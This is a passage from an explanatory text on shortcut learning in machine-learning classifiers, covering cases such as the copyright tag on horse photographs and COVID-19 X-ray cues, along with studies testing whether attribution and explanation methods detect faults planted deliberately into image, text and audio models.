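Lapuschkin and colleagues examined two classifiers for PASCAL VOC 2007, a widely used set of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises an image's local patterns as a list of statistics. Both recognised horses accurately on the test data. For some horse photographs, however, the network's heat maps highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector model's heat maps highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a copyright tag. Nobody had noticed that about a fifth of the horse photographs had such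 a tag.

SpRAy sorted the Fisher vector model's heat maps for horses into four groups. The maps in one group highlighted a horse and rider, and those in another highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment. The other two groups highlighted the tag, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones. To test the hypothesis, the researchers cut the tag out of horse photographs, which greatly weakened the Fisher vector model's predictions but left the network's almost unchanged. When they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector model's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

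The researchers had first noticed the tag on individual heat maps, so finding it with SpRAy showed only that the method could detect a known fault. Aeroplanes were a better test, because the researchers had looked through the same neural network's heat maps for all 20 categories without noticing anything wrong with how it recognised them. SpRAy's eigenvalues, however, showed large gaps for that category, and one group of maps highlighted the borders of the image. The network accepts only square images, so software had added padding to the edges, and around aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output.

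### COVID-19 models at outside hospitals

Early in the pandemic, several teams published neural networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high reported accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee built networks in the same way to find out what they learned (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020; *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2021). The X-rays with COVID-19 came from a collection of 408 images, mostly taken from scientific papers, and those without it came from a collection of 112,120 images from one American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two collections therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

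The networks did well on held-out images from these collections but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. The researchers then trained networks on the Spanish images, hoping these would contain fewer shortcuts because the positive and negative X-rays all came from the Valencia region. These networks also did well on their own test data but badly on the American collection and the images from papers.

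A fall in performance can have several causes, so DeGrave and colleagues checked other possibilities. One was the size of the networks, but simpler models lost as much performance. Another was that the images from papers showed unusually visible disease, while many Spanish patients had a positive laboratory test but normal-looking lungs. To test this, the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, and the performance gap remained.

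The researchers then looked for particular cues the model might be using. They computed attributions with expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines. Some attribution maps highlighted the lungs, but many highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, arrows added to the image, the edges of the image, or the diaphragm. They also trained a pair of networks to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones and vice versa. These networks changed the lungs in medically sensible ways, but they also often added or removed the letters and altered the edges.

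To test the letters, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The predicted log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive one. They also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four of these raised the negative image's score more than the letter swap did, and none lowered the positive image's score more. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where shoulders tended to appear in the positive collection, raised the log odds by 6.57. These figures come from single images, so they show that the networks could respond strongly to the cues, but not how much of the overall accuracy depended on them.

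The study also found that testing a network at another hospital can miss a shortcut that works at both hospitals. The shoulders differed between positive and negative X-rays in Spain too, so a network that relied on them could keep some of its accuracy there without detecting any disease. Networks could also identify a patient's sex equally well in both sets of data, which would help them predict COVID-19 wherever more men than women had it.

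A year into the pandemic, a review found a lack of clinically viable models, and *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcuts as a major reason. The paper recommends checking the images before training, when developers can still balance the data or collect more.

### Shortcuts in models trained without labels

Many developers now start from a *foundation model*, which someone else has trained on a large dataset, often without labels. The model turns each image into a list of numbers, its *representation*, and the developers train a small classifier on these numbers. A shortcut in the representation can affect every classifier that uses it.

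Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for such shortcuts in PubMedCLIP, a foundation model for medical images. They used it to build a COVID-19 classifier with data from the same two collections that DeGrave and colleagues had combined, but this time the smaller collection also supplied negative X-rays. The classifier's accuracy, averaged over positive and negative cases, was 88.6%. It correctly classified all 45 negative test images from the American hospital but misclassified 40% of the 25 from the smaller collection as COVID-19.

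To find the cause, the researchers explained why PubMedCLIP represented two X-rays as similar. Their method, BiLRP, applies LRP to both images and combines the results to score each pair of patches, one from each image. For pairs of COVID-19 patients, the highest scores linked written annotations that appeared on both X-rays. The method didn't need diagnoses or any record of where the images came from.

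Kauffmann and colleagues found similar faults in general-purpose models. CLIP, which learns by matching images with captions, represented photographs of garbage trucks as similar partly because of a logo in the corner. When they added this logo to every truck photograph, the accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. Classifiers built on two other foundation models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, barely changed. But those models responded to people in photographs of fish, and their classifiers lost 3.6 and 7.5 percentage points on a balanced set of photographs that all contained people. The researchers therefore blame the training methods more than the data. For example, text in an image helps CLIP match the image to its caption, so CLIP learns to emphasise text.

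In another experiment, a simple detector inspected factory products by comparing each photograph with photographs of flawless products and reporting a defect if even the closest matches were too different. Attributions showed that part of its score came from fine-grained noise in the background. When the researchers switched to a better method of shrinking the photographs, which smoothed out the noise, the share of defects that the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%.

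Both repairs were simple. For CLIP, the researchers removed the internal features that responded most to text, which raised accuracy on photographs with the added logo to 85.0%. For the defect detector, the new shrinking method had lowered the F1 score, which combines missed defects and false alarms, from 0.92 to 0.80. Blurring every image slightly before the comparison raised it to 0.93. Repairing the foundation model itself, rather than one classifier, can help every classifier built on it.

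### Correcting the model

A shortcut often survives retraining because the data contain few cases that contradict it. Delzer and Bender compared five correction methods under these conditions, using five image datasets:

| Dataset | What should decide the answer | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | Whether a person is smiling | How opaque a watermark is |
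| CelebA Blond | Whether a person is blond | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Cancer in a tissue sample | Colour tint that differs between two hospitals |
| Follicles | Layers of cells around an ovarian follicle | Size of the follicle |

For each of the first four, they made two versions of 1,000 images, with 800 for training and 200 for validation (choosing settings and deciding when to stop training). In the symmetric version, the shortcut gives the right answer for 98% of the images in each class. In the asymmetric version, one class is split evenly and the other 98% to 2%. Each minority group, such as smiling people with a faint watermark, therefore has eight training images and two validation images. Follicles is a real medical dataset of 1,507 images, which the researchers left unchanged.

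Ordinary validation accuracy did not reveal the problem. The uncorrected network for symmetric Squares classified 97.5% of its validation images correctly. On a test set with equal numbers of images from all four groups, its accuracy was 51.1%, and only 1.8% in its worst group.

Two of the five methods do not use explanations. *Deep feature reweighting* (DFR) retrains only the network's last layer, using equal numbers of images from each group. *Group distributionally robust optimisation* (Group DRO) retrains the whole network, giving more weight to groups with large errors.

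Two more methods begin, like TCAV, by finding a direction v in the network's internal activity that represents the shortcut. P-ClArC removes this direction from every image's activity a and substitutes the average value for images without the shortcut. If v has length 1 and z is the average activity of those images,

corrected activity = a − (v · a)v + (v · z)v

RR-ClArC retrains the network with an added penalty, λ(∇h(a) · v)², to discourage it from responding to the shortcut. Here, ∇h(a) · v is the sensitivity that TCAV measures, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Both methods can damage useful information if v also represents something that should affect the answer.

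The fifth method, *counterfactual knowledge distillation* (CFKD), uses counterfactual explanations to create the missing images. A program alters each image until the network changes its answer, and a teacher judges whether the correct answer has changed as well. If the program changes the network's answer from "not smiling" to "smiling" only by darkening the watermark, the teacher still labels the image "not smiling". The altered image goes into the training data with that label, as an example of a person who isn't smiling but has a dark watermark. CFKD can therefore work even when a minority group is empty. Unlike the other four methods, it needs no group labels.

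This table gives the uncorrected network's average accuracy over the four groups, in percent, and the number of percentage points that each method added to it when those four methods received correct group labels:

| Dataset | Uncorrected (%) | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | +1.0 | +10.2 | +27.5 | +28.5 | +43.4 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | +5.8 | +9.0 | +17.1 | +24.3 | +23.4 |
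| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | +6.2 | +5.0 | +14.6 | +17.4 | +28.3 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | −1.2 | +4.6 | +6.2 | +21.1 | +27.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | +0.4 | +0.3 | +1.7 | +1.8 | +6.4 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | +0.7 | +1.0 | +0.9 | +2.4 | +11.0 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | +7.9 | +17.3 | +16.8 | +26.0 | +23.4 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | +6.4 | +5.6 | +6.1 | −0.3 | 0.0 |
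| Follicles | 72.5 | +10.2 | +6.7 | +4.1 | +7.3 | +11.4 |

CFKD did best in six of the nine settings and was the only method to help much on CelebA Blond. On asymmetric Camelyon17, CFKD did not change average accuracy, and accuracy in the worst group fell from 42.1% to 36.2%.

CFKD's results depend on a very good teacher. The teacher here was another neural network, which the researchers had trained on balanced data that no real team would have. A human expert would have to judge four altered images for every original, or 4,000 for a dataset of 1,000. The comparison also puts DFR at a disadvantage. Its inventors recommend retraining on images that the network has not seen, but Delzer and Bender had no unseen images left for this. DFR therefore usually worked with 32 images that the network already classified almost perfectly, which left little to learn. On Follicles, where it had 372 images,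 DFR came second. Since the researchers started from only one network per setting, differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

### Where SpRAy's grouping failed

In practice, nobody has labelled which images contain an unknown shortcut. Delzer and Bender therefore repeated the comparison with group labels from SpRAy. The labels were almost perfect on Squares. On CelebA Blond, they could get no usable labels, probably because gender affects many parts of a face and has no single place on a heat map. They also failed to get usable labels on asymmetric CelebA Smiling. On the symmetric version, SpRAy assigned 30 images to the group of unsmiling people with a dark watermark, but only 20% of those images had one.

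Poor labels can make a correction harmful. RR-ClArC raised the average group accuracy on Follicles from 72.5% to 79.8% with correct labels, but lowered it to 68.8% with SpRAy's labels. In the other datasets, the validation data could not be used to detect such failures reliably, because the accuracy for a group of two images can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

Even the successes took a lot of manual work. Standard clustering programs almost never found the right groups, so the researchers plotted the heat maps as points on a two-dimensional chart and drew the boundaries by hand. They also had to try different layers of the network and many other settings. They knew which shortcut they were looking for and doubt that someone without that knowledge could get the same results.

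Some of the failures might have been useful discoveries. On symmetric Camelyon17, SpRAy separated out images with a black bar across them instead of separating the two colour tints. All of these images showed healthy tissue, so the bar was another possible shortcut. On CelebA Blond, the groups often followed the background colour. Delzer and Bender did not test whether the networks relied on either cue, but a team preparing a model for release would want to.

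### Screening cues in text classifiers

Heat maps are less convenient for cues that have no location in the text, such as sentence length. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) looks for cues in the training data first, then checks whether the model uses them. Its main test is natural language inference, a task in which the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Earlier research had shown that models for this task often treat shared words as a sign that the second sentence follows, and words like "not" as a sign of contradiction.

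UNMASK has four stages:

1. A language model reads examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false, for example whether the second sentence contains "no", "not" or "never".
2. The software repairs faulty code, merges duplicates and looks for patterns that go with a particular label. A pattern has to pass a statistical test, with a correction for the number of patterns tried, and then pass again on separate data.
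3. The software checks whether the trained classifier predicts the associated label too often when the pattern is present but the label is wrong. For patterns that pass, a language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct answer. If the classifier's probability for the associated label then falls by a statistically significant amount of more than 3 percentage points, the pattern counts as verified.
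4. The same lines of code sort the training data into groups for a correction method such as DFR.

From 5,000 examples, the first stage produced 625 candidates. Removing duplicates and faulty code left 172, from which the statistical tests and a ranking selected 10. The third stage verified 9 of these for BERT and 6 for RoBERTa, two older language models whose shortcuts earlier researchers had already studied. Four of the ten show how the data and the classifier can disagree:

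| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Fall in probability (points) | Verified for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Follows | 3.49 | 15.0 | Both |
| Negation in the second sentence | Contradicts | 2.86 | 7.9 | Both |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | Contradicts | 8.05 | 10.1 | BERT only |
| "Always" or "every", then "never" or "no" | Contradicts | 10.01 | 7.4 | Neither |

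The odds ratio measures how strongly a pattern is associated with the label in the data. The pattern with the highest ratio failed verification, and Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a strong association in the data does not guarantee that a model uses it. The third pattern is better evidence for this than the last one. Removing the last pattern lowered the probability by 7.4 points, about as much as removing some verified patterns did, so it must have failed the test of statistical significance, probably because it occurs in only 1% of contradictions. For rare patterns, "not verified" may only mean that there were too few examples.

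Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the pipeline on film reviews, where it should find nothing wrong because words like "awful" are legitimate evidence of a negative opinion. Many such words passed the statistical tests, but the third stage tested 13 patterns in two datasets and verified none. This suggests that the third stage produces few false alarms, although the check used only one trained model per dataset.

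The corrections had mixed success. On a test set designed so that the shared-words shortcut fails, the best method raised BERT's accuracy by 12.6 points to 65.0%. RoBERTa started at 74.5% and gained 4.1 points. Another task was to detect toxic online comments, where the risk was that the model would treat any mention of a religion or race as toxic. UNMASK's ten patterns covered six of the eight identities human annotators labelled, missing "male" and "female". Using these patterns, DFR raised accuracy in BERT's worst group from 59.0% to 71.8%, slightly above the 70.1% an earlier study achieved with human labels. DFR raised it to 64.8% using a simple list of the words most associated with toxicity, all of them insults. With a different correction method, however, the list did better than UNMASK (69.3% against 66.0%).

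The rewriting step is a weak point because a rewrite can change other things along with the pattern, although 94 of 100 rewritten examples checked still had the right answer. When several patterns occur together, the language model removes them all at once, so the measured effect may overstate the importance of each. The pipeline also cannot find cues that can't be written as a short line of code, such as writing style.

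### Could subgroup testing find the same faults?

A sceptic could say that none of this requires explanations, because an evaluator could compare a classifier's accuracy on horse photographs with and without the tag. The comparison would reveal the fault and, unlike a heat map, measure its size.

Several of the cases support the sceptic. Before computing any attributions, DeGrave and colleagues tested their models on Spanish X-rays and found that they failed. Kauffmann and colleagues could see the false alarms as soon as they separated the test images by source. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tests datasets for named cues. If a "detective" model for one cue, such as sharpness, can tell COVID-19 X-rays from the others, that cue is available as a shortcut. The study found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in one popular collection and neither in three collections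 that medical professionals put together.

The usual reply is that someone must first know which subgroup to test. Nobody had recorded which horse photographs had a tag, because nobody had noticed the tags. Kauffmann and colleagues needed to know the source of each X-ray to compare the groups, but BiLRP highlighted the annotations without that information. Testing every possible subgroup doesn't solve the problem either, because twenty yes-or-no properties form 190 pairs, and each pair divides the data into four groups, many of them too small to test.

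Sometimes the test data doesn't contain the subgroup. In the first dataset that DeGrave and colleagues used, every positive image came from one collection and every negative image from another, so no division of the test data could have separated the disease from the source. The attributions still highlighted the letters, and the researchers then created the missing cases by swapping the letters.

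The reply shows that evaluators need a source of hypotheses, but explanations are not the only one. UNMASK gets its hypotheses from a language model that reads the data, and hospital records or a conversation with the people who collected the images can also supply them. On CelebA Blond, SpRAy could not separate men from women, while an evaluator with the dataset's own gender labels could have compared the two groups in minutes. It therefore makes sense to test every recorded attribute first, and to use explanations to look for cues that nobody has recorded. Published discoveries cannot show how often that search succeeds, because they leave out the shortcuts that everyone missed. Measuring the success rate requires models in which researchers have deliberately planted faults.

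However a team finds a shortcut, it needs a subgroup test to know whether the repair worked. The test needs enough cases in which the cue points to the wrong answer. If the true accuracy on these cases is around 50%, 100 cases are enough to estimate it to within about 10 percentage points at 95% confidence, and 400 are enough to estimate it to within about 5.

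## Do explanations reveal faults planted on purpose?

Researchers deliberately train a fault into a model to measure how often explanations reveal it. They might add a hospital tag to the training X-rays of one class, confirm that the model depends on the tag, and then check whether explanations of the model reveal this dependence. They run the same check on a model without the fault to measure how often explanations cause false alarms.

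Planting faults is the fairest available test of explanations, because researchers know the right answer and can count the misses. The test also lets them estimate the two rates needed to calculate a likelihood ratio. Its main weakness is that researchers choose the faults, and real ones may be of other kinds. Planted cues also reveal little about most process assumptions. For example, no explanation of a model would contain the evidence that medical costs are a poor proxy for need.

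### Huskies, wolves and snow

Ribeiro and colleagues included an early experiment of this kind in the 2016 paper that introduced LIME. They picked 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

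The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten predictions without explanations. Eight were right, and the two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it distinguished wolves from huskies. They then saw LIME explanations for the same photographs and answered again. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or the background rose from 12 to 25.

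The explanations may not account for all of this large change. No students looked at the photographs a second time without explanations, and 12 had already guessed the cue from the predictions alone. The experiment also didn't include a good classifier, so we can't tell how many students would have lost trust in one after seeing its explanations.

*LIMEtree* (2020) raises a doubt about LIME's explanation. LIME hid each patch of the photograph by filling it with the patch's average colour, and the average colour of snow is an off-white that still looks like snow. The classifier's answers on the other 60 photographs also indicate that it relied on snow, so the doubt is only about whether LIME was a dependable way to detect this.

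A later experiment, in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), added the missing comparison groups. It used a similar set of husky and wolf pictures to bias a model, and participants had to learn to predict the model's answers. One group saw explanations while learning, another saw none, and a third saw maps of the eye-catching parts of each picture, computed without the model. The group that saw these maps was worse at predicting the model's answers than the group that saw no explanations.

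### Scrambled weights and shuffled labels

Julius Adebayo, a computer scientist then at Google and later at MIT, led three studies that tested explanations more systematically. In the first, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues damaged networks so badly that any faithful explanation should have changed. They replaced the learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the one nearest the output back to the first, and compared the heat maps after each step. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its heat maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

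Plain gradients and GradCAM, which makes a coarse map from a network's last convolutional layer, changed as they should when layers were randomized. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced nearly the same maps no matter how many layers were randomized. Its maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks outlines without using a model.

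With integrated gradients, the signs of the scores became unrelated to the original ones almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the outline of a bird stayed visible in the map. The formula multiplies the gradients by the difference between the image and the baseline, so the image shows through even when the gradients are meaningless. An evaluator who looked only at the strength of the scores could easily mistake such a map for a real explanation.

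*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes how widely these results apply. It tested networks on pictures of two objects, such as a shape and a digit, with one network trained to classify the shape and another the digit. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object for each network, and its maps differed from those for a random network, so it passed the check. Evaluators should therefore run the check on the images and task at hand.

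### Backgrounds, wrong labels and reset weights

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), planted several kinds of fault and asked which ones attributions could reveal.

To plant the first fault, the researchers pasted every bird in the training data onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The network then classified empty skies and empty forests with 97% accuracy, which confirmed that it had learned the backgrounds. The researchers compared the maps from 15 attribution methods with an ideal map that covered only the background. Their measure of visual similarity is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and two scored below 0.1. All 15 scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against a more lenient ideal, but that ideal weighted the background by each method's own map of the empty scene,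 so part of the agreement was built in.

The second fault was to flip 10% of the training labels. For a mislabelled picture, the maps looked much the same whether the network had learned from the wrong label or the right one, with similarities from 0.73 to 0.99, so they were little help in finding the bad labels. A third test reset the upper layers of a network, and guided backpropagation and several related methods were again insensitive to the change.

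In the last test, the researchers gave pictures of clothes to a network trained to read handwritten digits. Its gradient maps had a visual similarity of 0.70 to those of a network trained on clothes, although the two networks' rankings of the pixels were unrelated. Someone comparing the maps by eye could have missed that the model had been trained for a different task.

Fifty-four people then played the part of a quality tester at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs, the model's answers and one type of map, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). These are the median ratings:

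| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Most people who rated the background model said the map had not highlighted what they expected, yet some still recommended the model. With integrated gradients, its median rating was the same as the sound model's. People rejected the model with wrong labels more firmly, but mainly because they could see that its answers were wrong. An evaluator looking for a shortcut won't see such errors in ordinary test data. Adebayo and colleagues caution that people may rely less on the answers in tasks where they lack expertise.

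### Making sure that the model uses the cue

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) point out a flaw in the sky and bamboo test. They found that a network trained on those pictures could also be highly accurate using the animals alone, so a correct map need not show only the background.

Their remedy is to make the original picture useless for predicting the label. They took photographs of two similar bird species, reassigned the labels at random, and then altered every photograph with a positive label, for example by adding a watermark or blurring a region. A network that ignores the alteration would be right only half the time on average, so one that is right more than 95% of the time must be using it. Of 100 networks trained this way, 70 reached that level.

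For these networks, nearly all of the attribution should fall inside the altered region. SHAP did best of five methods, but on average it placed only 69% of the attribution in regions that covered 40% of the image. A random map would have placed 40% there. SHAP's success also varied a lot with the type of alteration. The methods were often better at showing that a watermark was present than that the network had responded to its absence, so a map for a negative prediction can be especially misleading. Only SHAP improved consistently as the network became more accurate and relied more on the alteration, and only with watermarks.

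Zhou and colleagues ran the same kind of test on text. They gave random labels to beer reviews, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. Because the labels were random, the classifier must have used the articles to reach its accuracy of more than 97%. Yet the articles received 8.6% of its total attention weight, only slightly more than their 7.9% share of the words. *Rationale models*, which first select some words and then classify the text from those words alone, did far better, nearly always selecting the articles. In a harder version, only the articles in one half of each review matched the label, but these models also selected articles from the other half.

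### Cues that the user does not know about

In most of these tests, the researchers knew what to look for in the map, but an evaluator with a new model usually doesn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examined this problem in the third study, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. In each task, they tied one class to a small text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

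To confirm each fault, the researchers took images that lacked the cue and that the network had assigned to other classes, added the cue, and counted how many the network reassigned to the class tied to that cue. They considered a network faulty if it reassigned more than 85% of the images, and sound if it reassigned fewer than 10% for every cue.

Attributions found the tag when it was in the image. On the hand X-rays, the faulty network's maps had a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 to an ideal map that marked only the tag. But the maps of a sound network, which ignored the tag, still had a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61. On the dog photographs, plain gradients would have pointed to the wrong network, because the sound network's maps were closer to the ideal (0.76) than the faulty network's (0.71). For the blur, no attribution method reached a similarity above 0.35 in any of the three tasks.

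If the evaluator looked only at images without the tag, the maps could not reveal it. TCAV had a similar limit. When the researchers tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist, its results looked alike for faulty and sound networks. It did detect the tag and the stripes when they tested for them, and it raised no false alarm on sound networks. Influence functions helped only if the evaluator started from an image with the cue.

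Two hundred people then rated models on the same five-point scale. Half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told one group about possible false cues and told the other nothing. The median ratings were:

| Explanation | Sound model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
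| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who knew about the cues and had TCAV rejected the faulty model. Among people who had not been told about the cues, SmoothGrad and TCAV still lowered the median rating for the faulty model from 4 to 3 and left the sound model at 4. But a 3 is a neutral rating, and a team with a release date would probably ship the model.

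Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reply that the similarity measure judges maps poorly. In their trial of it, heat maps of pure noise scored 0.965 against the ideal, where a perfect map scored 1. They propose testing whether anything in an explanation distinguishes faulty models from sound ones. For each of three cues, they trained 100 networks with the fault and 100 without it. They then trained a classifier to tell from a single explanation which kind of network had produced it, and tested it on 60 unseen networks.

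Using integrated-gradients maps, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time on one set of simple pictures and at least 98% of the time on another. It succeeded even with images that lacked the cue and came from unrelated classes, where a person would see nothing odd. So the maps contain more information than people can use. However, the classifier had learned from 140 networks with and without the same cue, and an organisation facing an unknown fault has no such collection.

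### False alarms on sound models

Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, found that some attribution methods were more likely than others to credit features wrongly. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct recent test, in *Feature salience*. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same 9,600 photographs. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in one version, on half of each in another, and on none in the third.

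The networks trained on the first version had learned to use the watermark. Their AUC was 0.92 on similar photographs and fell to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. In the other two versions, the watermark was not linked with either animal.

All five attribution methods highlighted the watermark for all three kinds of network, including those that had never seen one in training. The presence of a watermark in the test photograph explained more than 45% of the variation in how strongly the maps highlighted that area, but the watermark's link to the animal in training explained at most 3%. A highlighted watermark is therefore almost no evidence that the network relies on it (the likelihood ratio is close to 1).

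Clark and colleagues argue that researchers should re-examine earlier successes, including the finding about the copyright tag on the horse photographs, because their own test included the same attribution method with the same settings. The maps in that case are weaker evidence than they first seemed. The conclusion still holds because Lapuschkin and colleagues also tested the tag by intervention.

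### Coughs and laughter

Results for sound recordings are somewhat more encouraging. In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025) added coughs to every "happy" recording in a collection of emotional speech. A classifier's AUC for "happy" rose from 0.761 to 0.943, so the classifier had evidently learned to rely on the coughs.

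To explain a prediction, the researchers divided the recording into tenths of a second, made about 3,000 copies with random stretches silenced, and ran the classifier on each. They then trained a random forest to identify which silences changed the answer. Its scores distinguished moments with a cough from moments without one, with an average AUC of 0.92. In a published example, the explanation for a classifier trained on clean recordings put most weight on the word "great" but some on the cough. The researchers suggest that the cough affected this classifier slightly because its training data contained so few coughs. If so, the score was faithful, but an evaluator could still mistake it for evidence of a learned shortcut.

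The follow-up uses sounds that naturally occur together, and nobody has to specify in advance which sound might be causing the fault. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, trained classifiers on clips of applause with laughter, birds with wind, cars with male speech, liquids with female speech, and dogs with clocks. They kept only the moments that mattered most to each prediction, used six audio-language models to describe them, and used another language model to list the sounds that recurred. A sound stayed on the list if it appeared in descriptions from at least three of the six models.

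Four of the five classifiers had learned the shortcut. The liquid classifier's accuracy, averaged over liquid and other clips, fell from 85% to 58% when the speech was absent. For three of these four classifiers, the lists included laughter, male speech and speaking. The list for birds gave only "continuous sound", so an evaluator would have to go back to the recordings. The dog classifier had not learned to use clocks, and they were not on its list.

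That last result is the useful check for false alarms, but it is a single case. The clean classifiers' lists never included the companion sounds either, but their training clips contained none of these sounds. Some lists also had odd entries, such as "explosion" for dense applause and "sneezing" for a small dog, which a person would have to recognise as mistakes.

### Are planted faults like natural ones?

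Some methods do pass these tests. Plain gradients respond to scrambled weights, rationale models find the planted articles, and TCAV finds a visible tag if someone thinks to test for it. Later researchers also disputed a central measurement in each of Adebayo's three studies. These are fair objections to the details, but they don't restore confidence in reading heat maps by eye, because Zhou's and Clark's tests avoid the disputed measurements and reach similar conclusions.

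Planted faults are in some ways easier to find than natural ones, though it is hard to say how the two compare overall. A planted tag often sits in one place, appears on every image of a class and almost completely controls the answer. Among natural faults, the copyright tag appeared on only a fifth of the horse photographs, and a cue such as gender is spread over a whole face. Newer tests therefore vary the strength of the fault. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) varies the share of training pictures of dogs that carry a coloured patch, from none to all in 17 steps. *Hide and Seek* (2026) does much the same with coloured blocks and checks whether explanations track the classifier's growing reliance on them. For TCAV, the correlation between explanation and reliance was −0.42 on one dataset and 0.27 on another.

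In other ways, the experiments are harder than real work. Participants saw only a few maps of a model they had no stake in, and they could not run tests or question the people who collected the data. A radiologist who has seen hospital tags cause trouble before would know to look for them. An evaluator who can change the inputs can also rule out more false alarms. In Clark's experiment, showing each network the same photographs with and without the watermark would have identified the networks that used it. But evaluators can't run such a test for a cue nobody suspects, so the misses in the 2022 study are a more serious problem than the false alarms.

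Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run", in which developers test their explanation method on models certain to use a known feature before trusting it on the real one. The fruit importer could train some networks on crates with a planted sticker and others on crates without one, shuffle the networks, and have inspectors flag the suspicious ones from heat maps alone. With only ten faulty networks, the estimate would be rough. If inspectors flagged six of them, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 88% at 95% confidence. If they flagged 60 out of 100, the range would be about 50% to 70%.

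In the table below, "known in advance" means that whoever judged the explanations knew which fault to look for.

| Fault | Source | Known in advance? | What the explanations revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow behind wolves | Ribeiro and colleagues | No | 25 of 27 students named the background with LIME, and 12 did without it |
| Scrambled weights | Adebayo and colleagues, 2018 | Yes | Gradient and GradCAM maps changed, but guided backpropagation maps did not |
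| Sky and bamboo backgrounds | Adebayo and colleagues, 2020 | Yes for the map scores, not stated for participants | Most maps covered the background, but participants were unsure |
| 10% wrong labels | Adebayo and colleagues, 2020 | Yes for the map scores, not stated for participants | Maps did not help, and participants relied on the wrong answers |
| Altered regions in bird photographs | Zhou and colleagues | Yes | SHAP did best but was uneven |
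| Articles in beer reviews | Zhou and colleagues | Yes | Rationale models found them, but attention barely beat chance |
| Tag or stripes | Adebayo and colleagues, 2022 | Yes | Attributions and TCAV found them, but only TCAV led people to reject the model |
| Tag or stripes | Adebayo and colleagues, 2022 | No | No method led people to reject the model |
| Blurred background | Adebayo and colleagues, 2022 | Yes | Attributions and TCAV both struggled |
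| Square, stripe or noise | Cardozo and colleagues | Yes, through training examples | A classifier could recognise faulty networks from maps |
| Watermark on dogs | Clark and colleagues | Yes | Maps highlighted it for faulty and sound networks alike |
| Coughs in happy speech | Bolaños and colleagues, 2025 | Yes | Scores located the coughs with an AUC of 0.92 |
| Companion sounds | Bolaños and colleagues, 2026 | No | Lists named three of four learned shortcuts and hinted at the fourth |

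## How people read and misread explanations

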